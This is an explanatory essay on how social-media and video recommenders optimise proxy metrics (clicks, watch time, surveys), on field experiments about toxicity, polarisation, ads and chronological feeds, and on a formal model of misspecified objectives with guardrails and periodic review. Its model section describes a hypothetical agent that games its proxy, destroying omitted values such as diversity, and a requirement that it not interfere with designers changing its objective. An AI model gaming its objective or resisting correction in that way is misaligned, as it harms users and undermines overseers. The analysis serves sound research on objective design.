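YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because people clicked before they could tell whether a video was what they wanted. In 2012 YouTube switched from clicks to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%, and that YouTube accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more value.

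YouTube then set itself the goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the start, and reached it that October. In a 2016 paper, Covington, Adams and Sargin of Google described a ranking model that estimated the expected watch time from showing a video, which is roughly the chance of a click multiplied by the time watched after a click. They preferred this to the click rate because it penalised videos that people clicked and then abandoned.

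Watch time has its own bias towards videos that hold people's attention without satisfying them. YouTube began using satisfaction surveys around 2015, according to Stray. Goodrow explained that viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and that only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watch time". A model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't answer.

Three invented videos show the effect of each change.

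| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Watch time per showing | Viewers who give 4 or 5 stars | Valued watch time per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 10% | 0.5 | 3 seconds | 20% | 0.6 seconds |
| Conspiracy film | 4% | 10 | 24 seconds | 30% | 7.2 seconds |
| Woodworking lesson | 4% | 5 | 12 seconds | 80% | 9.6 seconds |

The video with the misleading thumbnail ranks first by clicks, the conspiracy film by watch time, and the lesson by valued watch time. The last column uses the simplifying assumption that satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long.

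The result depends on the conspiracy film having disappointed most of its viewers. If 80% of them had loved it, its valued watch time would be 19.2 seconds and it would rank first again. A film can completely satisfy a viewer and still persuade them to refuse a vaccine. YouTube evidently recognised this problem. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules or that misinform people in harmful ways. Human evaluators judged a sample, and classifiers extended their judgements to other videos. YouTube reported that by the end of that year, Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. The company defined the category and measured the fall itself, but the size of the fall suggests that relying on satisfaction surveys alone had left much of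 the problem unsolved.

Satisfaction can also be measured less directly than with a survey. In a 2019 paper on choosing the next video, Zhao and colleagues at Google sorted YouTube's predictions into engagement, which included clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, which included likes and ratings. The system raised each prediction to a power and multiplied the results together. Engineers set the powers by hand, so they still had to decide how much a like should count.

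### What Meta and YouTube disclose now

Meta and YouTube publish much less about their current formulas than X does. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts, ranking them by explicit signals such as likes and implicit ones such as viewing. This partly reversed its earlier special treatment of politics. In the same month Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, named watch time, likes and sends as the most important signals there. Sends matter more for reaching people who don't follow the account, which resembles the high weight X gives to copied links.

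Meta's 2026 publications on surveys show it moving in the direction YouTube took a decade earlier. For example, Meta asks Facebook viewers whether a video matches their interests. In its public explanations in 2025, YouTube still named clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes, but didn't say how much each one counts. None of these disclosures describes a measure of how a community is doing.

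### When the new term is also a proxy

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a designer who puts well-being into the proxy really does put well-being into it. Facebook could add only something it could count. Counting comments in place of well-being already did slight harm in the earlier example, where comments rose with revenue, and it can do more if comments rise as well-being falls. Suppose the designer adds a count of comments to the proxy A + B, which on its own leads to a true utility of 14.14. Unknown to the designer, comments rise by one for each point of engagement quality and fall by half for each point of well-being, because people also comment to quarrel. The new proxy is:

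A + B + (B − 0.5D) = A + 2B − 0.5D

With floors at zero, the agent still drives diversity and well-being to zero, but it now puts more into engagement quality than into revenue. It ends with revenue at 4.47 and engagement quality at 8.94, for a true utility of 13.42. If comments had instead risen by 0.2 for each point of well-being, true utility would have ended at 14.25, slightly higher than if nothing had been added.

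YouTube's history is more encouraging. Each new measure excluded some videos that had done well by exploiting the previous one, and the surveys measured something closer to what the company said it wanted. A new proxy can be better than the old one and still differ from the attribute it stands for. The designer therefore can't treat the problem as solved once the new term is added, because optimisation then begins to favour content that scores well on the term without having the attribute it is named after.

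Facebook's change to the angry reaction fits the model less well. Once an agent has used up the shared resource, improving an omitted attribute should reduce the proxy. Yet Facebook's users saw less misinformation and violence, and their activity stayed the same. Perhaps the ranking was inefficient, so the feed still had unused resources and could improve one attribute without reducing activity. Or activity may have fallen too little to notice. By one internal count, users left 429 million angry reactions a week and 63 billion likes. With less than 1% of the volume of likes, angry reactions may have strongly affected certain kinds of post while hardly changing total activity.

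## Do the attributes really compete?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, attributes compete once a platform reaches its resource limit. But Facebook's change to the angry reaction seemed to reduce misinformation without reducing activity. Researchers have tested whether real attributes compete as they do in the model, often using browser extensions that rearrange people's feeds without the platform's help.

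### What competition would look like

A platform below its limit can improve one attribute without lowering another, as with the even feed at (4, 4, 4, 4), which left part of its budget unused. A real platform, for example, might rank a hostile post above a civil one that would hold the user's attention just as long.

A small loss of engagement is harder to interpret. The table starts from a feed fully optimised for revenue and engagement quality, (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), and shows what the feed would lose if the recommender restored some well-being.

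| Well-being restored | Budget needed | Fall in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 9 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 25 | 13.4% |

The attributes compete at every step, but the first point of well-being reduces engagement very little. An experiment that modestly changes a feed and finds no measurable loss of engagement is therefore consistent with the model. A change that improves the community and also raises engagement would be a clearer sign of slack, because engagement could not rise if it were already at its maximum.

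The experiments mostly measure time, clicks and ads seen, which are better evidence about revenue than about engagement quality.

### Engagement and community outcomes

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with those of Facebook, Reddit and X. Its 9,386 participants used the platforms on desktop computers. For up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension gave each person either the normal feeds or one of the alternatives.

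| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
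| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Polarisation here means affective polarisation, or how much more people like their own party than the other one. Across all five rankers it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 49th percentile. On a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, reversing about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general.

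Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, or about an hour per person over six months. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform is already on the Pareto front between business and social goals. If X's ranking maximised active time, the gain on X would be impossible under the model. But X's published formula gives large weights to replies, shares and follows, so its ranking could have been near the maximum of that score and still left room for active time to rise. Stray writes in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's account, that they don't know why the platforms differed.

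The effect on polarisation is small, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the rankers did nothing and the outcomes were independent, at least one outcome would be statistically significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. But the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, and similar experiments found effects of similar size, so the effect is probably real.

The rankers' main drawback was in user experience rather than engagement. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. One reason may be that news about the other party is unpleasant. Stray also mentions that the team couldn't refine the rankers with users, as a company would. The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, news knowledge or support for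 partisan violence.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted a narrower kind of content. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and flagged those with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what the 1,256 participants, all X users, normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension spent one week moving these posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others.

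People who saw fewer of these posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees cooler. Those who saw fewer also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while using the feed. The emotional effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement. But the group with fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in its control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. In the group with more hostile posts, both rates were higher than in its control group. The study was small enough that chance could explain these differences, but they are also what we would expect if hostility attracts engagement. A drop in reposts of more than a third would matter to a platform, so we can't conclude from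 this experiment that a platform can reduce hostility without reducing engagement.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of competition. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text from some of the 742 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube users in the study. It hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would otherwise have seen. An index of their engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Their time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, and the number of ads they saw fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter.

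Some of that time went to related sites where the extension hid nothing, mostly other social media. Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on these sites, an increase of 22%. If only one platform removes toxic posts, it may therefore lose users' time to rivals that don't. If all platforms removed them, each might lose less.

The same intervention may also hurt the people it seems to protect. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) analysed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, some of whom had toxic posts and comments hidden from them for six weeks. In that group, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

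The researchers had expected that the effects could go either way. They point to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A user who sees a friend's angry post about an election learns what the friend cares about and that other people are there. The extension hid toxic political posts, and most of those with an identifiable party came from the user's own side. The harm was also concentrated among people who mainly used Facebook or X, where people follow one another, and almost absent among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics.

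Hiding random posts had no such effect, so disrupting the feed doesn't explain the result. Still, the effect on symptoms is at least three times what Cunningham and colleagues describe as typical for broad outcomes such as well-being, and surprising results from small samples often shrink when someone repeats the study. By the earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting an effect of 0.15 takes about 700 people in each group. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers lowers that number, but the study had only 664 people across all groups. The team also added the loneliness questions partway through, so fewer people answered them.

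Time away from a platform, by contrast, seems to improve well-being. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Using Facebook less may therefore be good for people even if removing its toxic posts makes them worse off.

Engagement therefore seems to compete with civility, at least on Facebook, while a platform can reduce polarisation a little without giving up much. It is harder to tell whether community well-being competes with the other attributes, because its parts can move in opposite directions. Hiding toxic posts could make a community more civil but its members lonelier, and the model's single number for well-being would then depend on how the designer weighted civility and loneliness.

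### Engagement and what people endorse

Ranking political posts for engagement can go against users' preferences. The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed preferred the chronological political tweets to the ranked ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and the political ones expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets.

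Over the whole feed, though, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets, which made them happier as well as angrier. Ranking by engagement evidently shows people some things they want, such as a friend's good news or a good joke.

Epstein and colleagues' comparison of X's ranking with users' stated values points to the same conflict. Andrew Myers writes in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that the algorithm drifts further from what users care about as it gets better at reading their behaviour. The study doesn't establish this, because it compared different feeds rather than earlier and later versions of the algorithm. The researchers have built an extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values, but they warn that it could echo people's own tastes.

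The study of toxic content by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues includes a survey experiment with 4,120 people, which separates attention from approval more directly than a comparison of feeds can. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although doing so earned them nothing and took time. The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts again. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. They wanted about the same for a post with swearing as for a neutral one, and found the post with swearing more entertaining. Both kinds of post could therefore bring a feed more clicks, but probably only the hateful kind would make users worse off.

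Even where wanted and hostile posts overlap, a platform may be able to reduce hostility without showing users posts they want less. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by whether users wanted them, hostility towards the other party hardly changed. But each tweet could score only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tied. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side, and it replaced no tweet with one the user wanted less. Finer scores would produce fewer ties and probably smaller gains.

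### Engagement and diversity

On Spotify, whether engagement competes with diversity depends on whether diversity is measured for each listener or across the platform. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) compared two groups of users. One group saw podcasts that were popular with people of similar demographics, and the other saw podcasts matched to their taste in music. The personalised recommendations raised podcast listening by about 29%. They made each person's listening about 12% less diverse but listening across the platform about 6% more diverse, because people heard more of what they each liked and their tastes differed. A designer would therefore face a trade-off if the goal were variety within each feed, but not if it were helping niche podcasts find an audience.

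At Netflix, engagement and diversity seem to rise together. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that going back to matrix factorisation, the personalised method the company had used about ten years earlier, would reduce engagement by 4% and make viewing less diverse. A list of the most popular titles would also make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would add hardly any diversity, so people apparently don't watch more widely just because the homepage has more variety.

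These estimates compare Netflix's system with worse ones. A better system can increase both diversity and viewing, even if making that system favour diversity more would reduce viewing. To find the trade-off, Netflix would have to make its present system favour diversity more and see whether viewing falls. Google did roughly this when it adjusted the diversity stage of Discover. Both diversity and engagement rose, so the feed had evidently not reached the point where more diversity reduces engagement.

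Facebook may also have been able to add political diversity with little loss of engagement. During the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues, working with Meta, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 users over three months (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that the change had no effect on the time people spent on Facebook. It had no measurable effect on polarisation either, so a more diverse feed did not by itself improve relations between the parties.

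Diversity may compete more with satisfaction than with engagement. The two rankers that added the most unfamiliar political content to feeds, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, were the ones that made people's experiences worse. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference, users saw fewer from the other political side. There is little evidence on whether diversity competes with ad revenue, because none of these experiments measured both. Time spent is the nearest substitute for ad revenue, but it doesn't reflect what advertisers pay to appear beside different kinds of content.

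### Ad revenue and users' satisfaction

Ads and posts share a screen, so this pair should be the easiest to trade off. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off with 1,810 American Facebook users. After six weeks of observation, a browser extension began hiding most ads for one group and replacing another group's ads with ones meant for other users. Each group had its own control group. The main test lasted six weeks, and the extension kept working for about thirteen more.

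Ads made up about 13% of the normal feed. Hiding them reduced that share by 82%, but people spent only 6% more time on Facebook and saw 9% more posts and comments. The response remained small over nineteen weeks. When asked how much money they would want for giving up Facebook for four weeks, people gave the same answers with and without ads.

A rough calculation from these figures supports the idea of a resource constraint. A user who would have seen 87 posts and 13 ads now sees about 95 posts and 2 ads. The total falls only from 100 items to about 97, so the extra posts mostly fill the space the ads had occupied. Attention looks limited, as the model assumes, but users don't seem to value the posts that ads displace very much.

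Facebook therefore has little reason to cut ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a nine-year experiment at the company in which the elasticity of time with respect to ads was 0.094. In other words, 10% fewer ads would raise time by about 0.9%. If ad prices stayed the same, revenue would fall by about 9%:

0.90 × 1.009 ≈ 0.91

In the model, a platform could give up most of its ad revenue for very little gain in satisfaction. On this part of the curve, designers who value both attributes equally would want more ads.

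The type of ad mattered more than the number. Users who saw ads targeted at other people clicked on ads much less, and in the long run their time on Facebook fell by 13%. Well-targeted ads therefore seem to raise both revenue and engagement, although the change in targeting did not affect how much people said Facebook was worth to them.

The experiment removed ads, so it doesn't show how people would react if Facebook doubled them. The survey about Facebook's value took place after six weeks and could have missed slower changes. The price people put on a month without Facebook is also a crude measure of satisfaction, since someone may find the ads irritating and still need Facebook to reach relatives.

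A platform can also earn more from ads by choosing posts that keep people scrolling, which matters more for the community than adding ads does. In the experiment on toxic posts, people saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook even though the extension hid no ads. Reducing toxicity can therefore lower ad revenue, even when extra ads themselves do users little harm.

### Is a chronological feed a good starting point?

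Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a chronological feed starts with high diversity and community well-being. Milli and colleagues' audit partly supports this, because tweets in the chronological feed were less angry and less hostile than those in the ranked feed.

The largest test had mixed results. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. Users who were given chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which fits the model. But on both platforms they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation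 and political knowledge didn't change measurably.

So a chronological feed can be better on civility and diversity but worse on accuracy. Engagement ranking, or the platforms' own quality terms, had evidently been filtering out some untrustworthy posts. In the model, community well-being starts high and can only fall as the recommender takes resources from it. But on Facebook, the ranking may have produced some of the well-being.

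In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some people switched the algorithm on for the first time and others switched it off, so the experiment tested the change in both directions.

Switching on X's feed algorithm raised engagement and moved people's political opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, according to figures quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* on Ben Werdmuller's site. Switching it off had little effect on people's views. A shift to the right isn't in itself a gain or loss in any of the four attributes, since people disagree about whether it is good.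 However, the effect on opinions did depend on which setting people started with.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional news media, and they began following conservative activists. They still followed those accounts when the algorithm was off, so their chronological feed still contained the activists' posts. A chronological feed on an established platform therefore partly reflects earlier ranking. The model leaves out such lasting effects.

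In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop steeply, because posts from companies, brands and publishers crowd out the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reports the remarks and points out that professional accounts post so often partly because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

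Mosseri was speaking while Australia considered a law that would make platforms offer an opt-out, and the company would lose revenue if many people used it. His figure of "as much as 50%" is also the largest fall, and the average could be far smaller. Constantin argues that Mosseri is complaining only about engagement and time, which legislators already consider the problem. But Mosseri also claimed that satisfaction falls, which would matter if Instagram published the evidence. Milli and colleagues found only a slight overall preference for ranked tweets, though Instagram may differ because it may carry more professional content than the accounts a typical Twitter user follows. A steep fall in satisfaction would be consistent with the model, in which a chronological feed can start low in engagement quality, but it would mean that the first stretch of optimisation greatly benefits users.

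### What trials on individual users miss

Nearly all these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so their friends went on sharing the same posts, and politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, the gains and losses could both be larger or smaller than in the trials.

One spillover has already appeared in an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, where people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, even though the experiment hid nothing they wrote. The average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Most people who read those posts were outside the experiment, so its measure of exposure leaves out their benefit. If everyone's feed changed, each person would see less toxicity both because the platform hid it and because others wrote less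 of it. The loss of engagement might also grow for the same reason.

Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them. Their extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarised people also share less polarising posts, and creators would adapt to whatever the new ranking rewarded. These are good reasons, but the experiment didn't test them. Creators can also adapt in unwelcome ways. For example, a publisher might learn to imitate the signs of compassion that a classifier detects.

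The mental-health result could also change at a larger scale. If toxic posts make people feel connected because their friends are all talking about the same quarrel, hiding the posts from one person leaves that person out of the conversation. Hiding them from everyone might end the quarrel or move the conversation to something else, but it might also leave everyone lonelier.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that experiments on viewers' beliefs don't measure how people learn from ranking what to post. If so, the Meta trials could have found no change in attitudes even if ranking had done serious harm over the years, because both the ranked and the chronological group would have been reading posts written for a ranked feed. The argument is plausible, and European political parties' complaints about Facebook fit it,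 but a trial that finds no effect on viewers isn't evidence for an effect on creators.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small platform where one person's behaviour could affect the next person's feed. Hundreds of participants arrived in turn, saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one and could then highlight it, which stood for a like or a share. Each action changed the ranking for later participants:

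popularity gained from a click = 1

popularity gained from a click and a highlight = 1 + η

The number η sets how strongly the platform rewards active engagement, and λ sets how much it personalises rankings. An action by a left-wing user, for example, counts in full in the ranking for other left-wing users, but its weight is multiplied by 1 − λ in the rankings for everyone else. At λ = 0 all users share one ranking, and at λ = 1 each political group has its own.

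Suppose 100 left-wing users arrive, 70 of them moderate and 30 extreme. Each clicks on an article that matches their views. The moderates highlight 10% of what they click and the extreme users 30%, because people with extreme views tend to be more active.

| Article | Clicks | Highlights | Popularity if η = 0 | Popularity if η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 70 | 7 | 70 | 770 |
| Extreme | 30 | 9 | 30 | 930 |

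These invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. When only clicks count, the moderate article ranks first. When each highlight counts as a hundred clicks, the extreme article ranks first, although most people chose the moderate one. The next moderate reader sees the extreme article at the top and is more likely to click on it, which raises its popularity again.

D'Ignazi and colleagues ran an experiment comparing a neutral ranking with one that combined a strong reward for highlights and strong personalisation. The combined ranking led people to read more extreme news and widened the gap between what left-wing and right-wing users read. The experiment can't separate the effects of the reward and the personalisation, although the researchers varied them one at a time in simulations. It also measured only clicks on a fixed stock of articles, so it doesn't show how writers would adapt to the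 ranking.

To capture these effects, a trial would have to change the feed for whole communities, for example by randomly choosing which of several hundred towns or language groups get the new ranking. Most friends and local creators would then share the same version of the feed. The trial would also need the platform's cooperation, many communities and enough time for people to change what they post. National politicians and large publishers write for every community at once, so their response would still be hard to measure.

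## How can attributes left out of the proxy be protected?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to stop an agent from sacrificing attributes that its proxy omits. The designer can forbid the agent from changing them or replace the proxy as conditions change. Companies already use rough versions of both. Designers can now also use language models to score posts for a social value and add that value to the objective.

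### Holding the omitted attributes still

The first remedy restricts the agent to states where every omitted attribute is unchanged. The proxy is the designer's true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values. Any gain in this proxy is then an equal gain in true utility (Proposition 2), because the two functions are identical in every state the agent can visit.

How much this helps depends on how much of the budget is idle. At (1, 1, 7, 7) none is idle, so the agent can't improve anything, and true utility stays at 16. At (1, 1, 6, 6), 26 units are idle. Revenue and engagement quality can each rise to 3.74, which raises true utility from 14 to 19.48.

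In the first case, the rule also blocks the trades that would have helped. A looser version lets diversity and well-being fall, but only to a chosen minimum. The table, which is not from the paper, shows where an agent starting from (1, 1, 7, 7) would end up. By Theorem 1, the agent always takes both omitted attributes down to the minimum.

| Minimum for diversity and well-being | Final revenue and engagement quality, each | Final true utility |
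|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 |

Any minimum from 3 to 6 avoids at least about 80% of the loss from having no protection, so the designer doesn't need to get the value exactly right.

The harder requirement is knowing which attributes to protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the omitted ones are presumably numerous and partly unknown. Some researchers have tried to limit an agent's overall effect on the world, which would also protect unlisted attributes, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

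### Limits on what a launch may worsen

Technology companies protect selected metrics when they decide whether to launch a change. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule behind Spotify's launch recommendations. In their example, a team wants to increase the minutes of music played. To keep music from growing at the expense of podcasts, the team makes podcast minutes a guardrail metric, which may not fall by more than a set margin. The team also checks whether the experiment was sound and whether any metric, including the share of users whose app crashes, has clearly worsened.

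A change passes a guardrail only if the data show that any fall is smaller than the margin. Finding no significant fall isn't enough, because a noisy test can miss a large one.

A change must pass every guardrail, so adding guardrails doesn't make it easier for a harmful change to get through. If a change cuts podcast listening by more than the margin, a podcast test at the 5% level will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. But with more guardrails, more harmless changes fail. Suppose a harmless change faces five independent guardrails and has an 80% chance of passing each one. It passes all five only 33% of the time. To guarantee an 80% chance overall, each test needs a 96% chance of passing the change, which takes nearly twice as many users. This gives a company a reason to protect fewer metrics, and those that are noisy or expensive to collect are obvious candidates to drop.

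Small losses can also add up. In the four-attribute example, a margin of 0.1 per launch would let the agent reduce diversity from 7 to 0 in 70 launches. A minimum protects an attribute only if it stays fixed instead of moving with the latest version of the feed.

### Long-running comparison groups

A company can detect losses that build up gradually by keeping some users on the old version for months. This longer comparison can also reverse the result of a short test. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. A launch rule that allowed only a tiny fall in watch time over two weeks might have rejected the change.

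In Facebook's test without most quality terms, by contrast, people saw only about 0.4% more posts after a month, but the later loss took two years to become apparent. In Hendrix's interview, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, says it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

In both cases the neglected attribute eventually affected how much people used the platform. If an attribute doesn't affect use, the company has to ask users about it. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users who had the new ranking for meaningful social interactions with users who had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, although Zuckerberg had cited well-being as a reason for the change. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect of 0.02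 standard deviations, so any direct benefit to users was probably very small. The comparison leaves out effects that reached both groups, such as publishers writing angrier posts.

Narrower questions have produced clearer results. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe, but no less common. Hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, but had no effect on general well-being. An internal Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment towards the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A platform could therefore set a guardrail for bullying much more easily than for well-being.

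### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy adds regular reviews to the model. At each review the designer looks at how the state has changed and then keeps the proxy, sends a new one or switches the agent off.

Reviews alone don't guarantee that attributes left out of the proxy are protected. A worst-case agent might raise revenue by 0.01 a day while cutting diversity at a rate of 100 a day. This raises the proxy, as the designer asked, but diversity would fall from 7 to zero in under two hours. Proposition 3 shows that the best result the designer can guarantee against such an agent is no change in utility, by switching the agent off immediately.

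This agent destroys diversity without using the freed resources. To rule out such waste, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it never changes the attributes more than it needs to for a given value of the proxy. From (1, 1, 7, 7), an efficient agent can lower diversity to 6 to raise revenue to 3.74. It can't lower diversity to 5 for the same revenue, because 6 is enough, and it can't cut diversity while part of the budget is unused.

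Under Theorem 3, the designer should put the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most true utility per extra unit of budget, in the proxy. If the agent is efficient, any small step that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because the agent can take resources only from attributes where they do less good and give them to attributes where they do more. Sensitivities change as the agent moves, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance while the gain grows in proportion to the distance, so the gain is larger close to the start.

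At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality are about seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so the designers in the example happened to pick the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four attributes are equally sensitive. If the agent continues past this point, diversity and well-being become the most sensitive attributes, so the original proxy is wrong.

To apply the rule, the designer has to rank the attributes by sensitivity, including those now outside the proxy. A company could give a few places in the feed to more varied posts, then to more ads, and compare the benefits. It would still have to decide how many dollars a point of diversity is worth. The estimates can be rough at the start because the sensitivities differ so much. Near the best state, the sensitivities are almost equal, but a mistake does little harm as long as the next review corrects it.

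### How often to review

Proposition 4 also requires the distance the agent can move between two reviews to be small enough that Theorem 3 still applies.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows why this matters. Suppose the agent follows the route in this example's first table, where revenue and engagement quality rise together while diversity and well-being fall together. Suppose also that it moves a distance of 1 each week (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). In the first week, revenue and engagement quality each rise by about 0.7, and diversity and well-being each fall by about 0.1. The agent reaches (5, 5, 5, 5) after 6.4 weeks.

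Suppose the designer reviews the proxy every four weeks. At week 4, true utility is 19.41, and the designer keeps the proxy. By week 8, the agent has gone slightly too far, and true utility is 19.76. The designer switches the proxy to diversity and well-being, and the agent reverses direction. From then on, true utility stays between 19.41 and 20.

With a review every thirteen weeks, the agent has almost exhausted diversity and well-being by the first review, and true utility is 15.84, below the starting value of 16. The designer switches the proxy, and thirteen weeks later the agent is back at (1, 1, 7, 7). The feed passes through its best state in both quarters, but a designer who looked only at the quarterly figures would see little change.

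Faster optimisation requires more frequent reviews. If software such as Google's tuning agents for Discover let a company optimise four times as fast, a review every four weeks would be about as useless as a quarterly review is at the current pace. Facebook's repairs were much slower than its optimisation. It took about three years to cut the weight of an angry reaction from five likes to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the agent not interfere with the designer's ability to change the proxy. A ranking model can't interfere by itself, but a company's attachment to its main metric can also make the proxy harder to change. Facebook tried showing people fewer posts that users considered "bad for the world", but cancelled the effort because people used Facebook less, according to Bernstein, Christin and colleagues in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*.

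### Trading one pair at a time

Even with regular reviews, the feed can stop short of the best state. Suppose it is at (4, 4, 4, 7.21), with too much well-being, and the proxy can hold only two attributes. The first three have equal sensitivities, so sensitivity doesn't single out any two of them. If the designer chooses revenue and engagement quality, the agent might take resources from diversity instead of well-being and make the feed worse. Theorem 3 offers no guarantee here, even though true utility is only 19.21.

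Proposition 5 solves this by combining the two remedies. At each review, the designer puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute in the proxy and makes the agent hold the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), this takes two rounds if the designer lets each trade finish:

| Round | Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
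| 1 | Revenue and diversity | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 18 |
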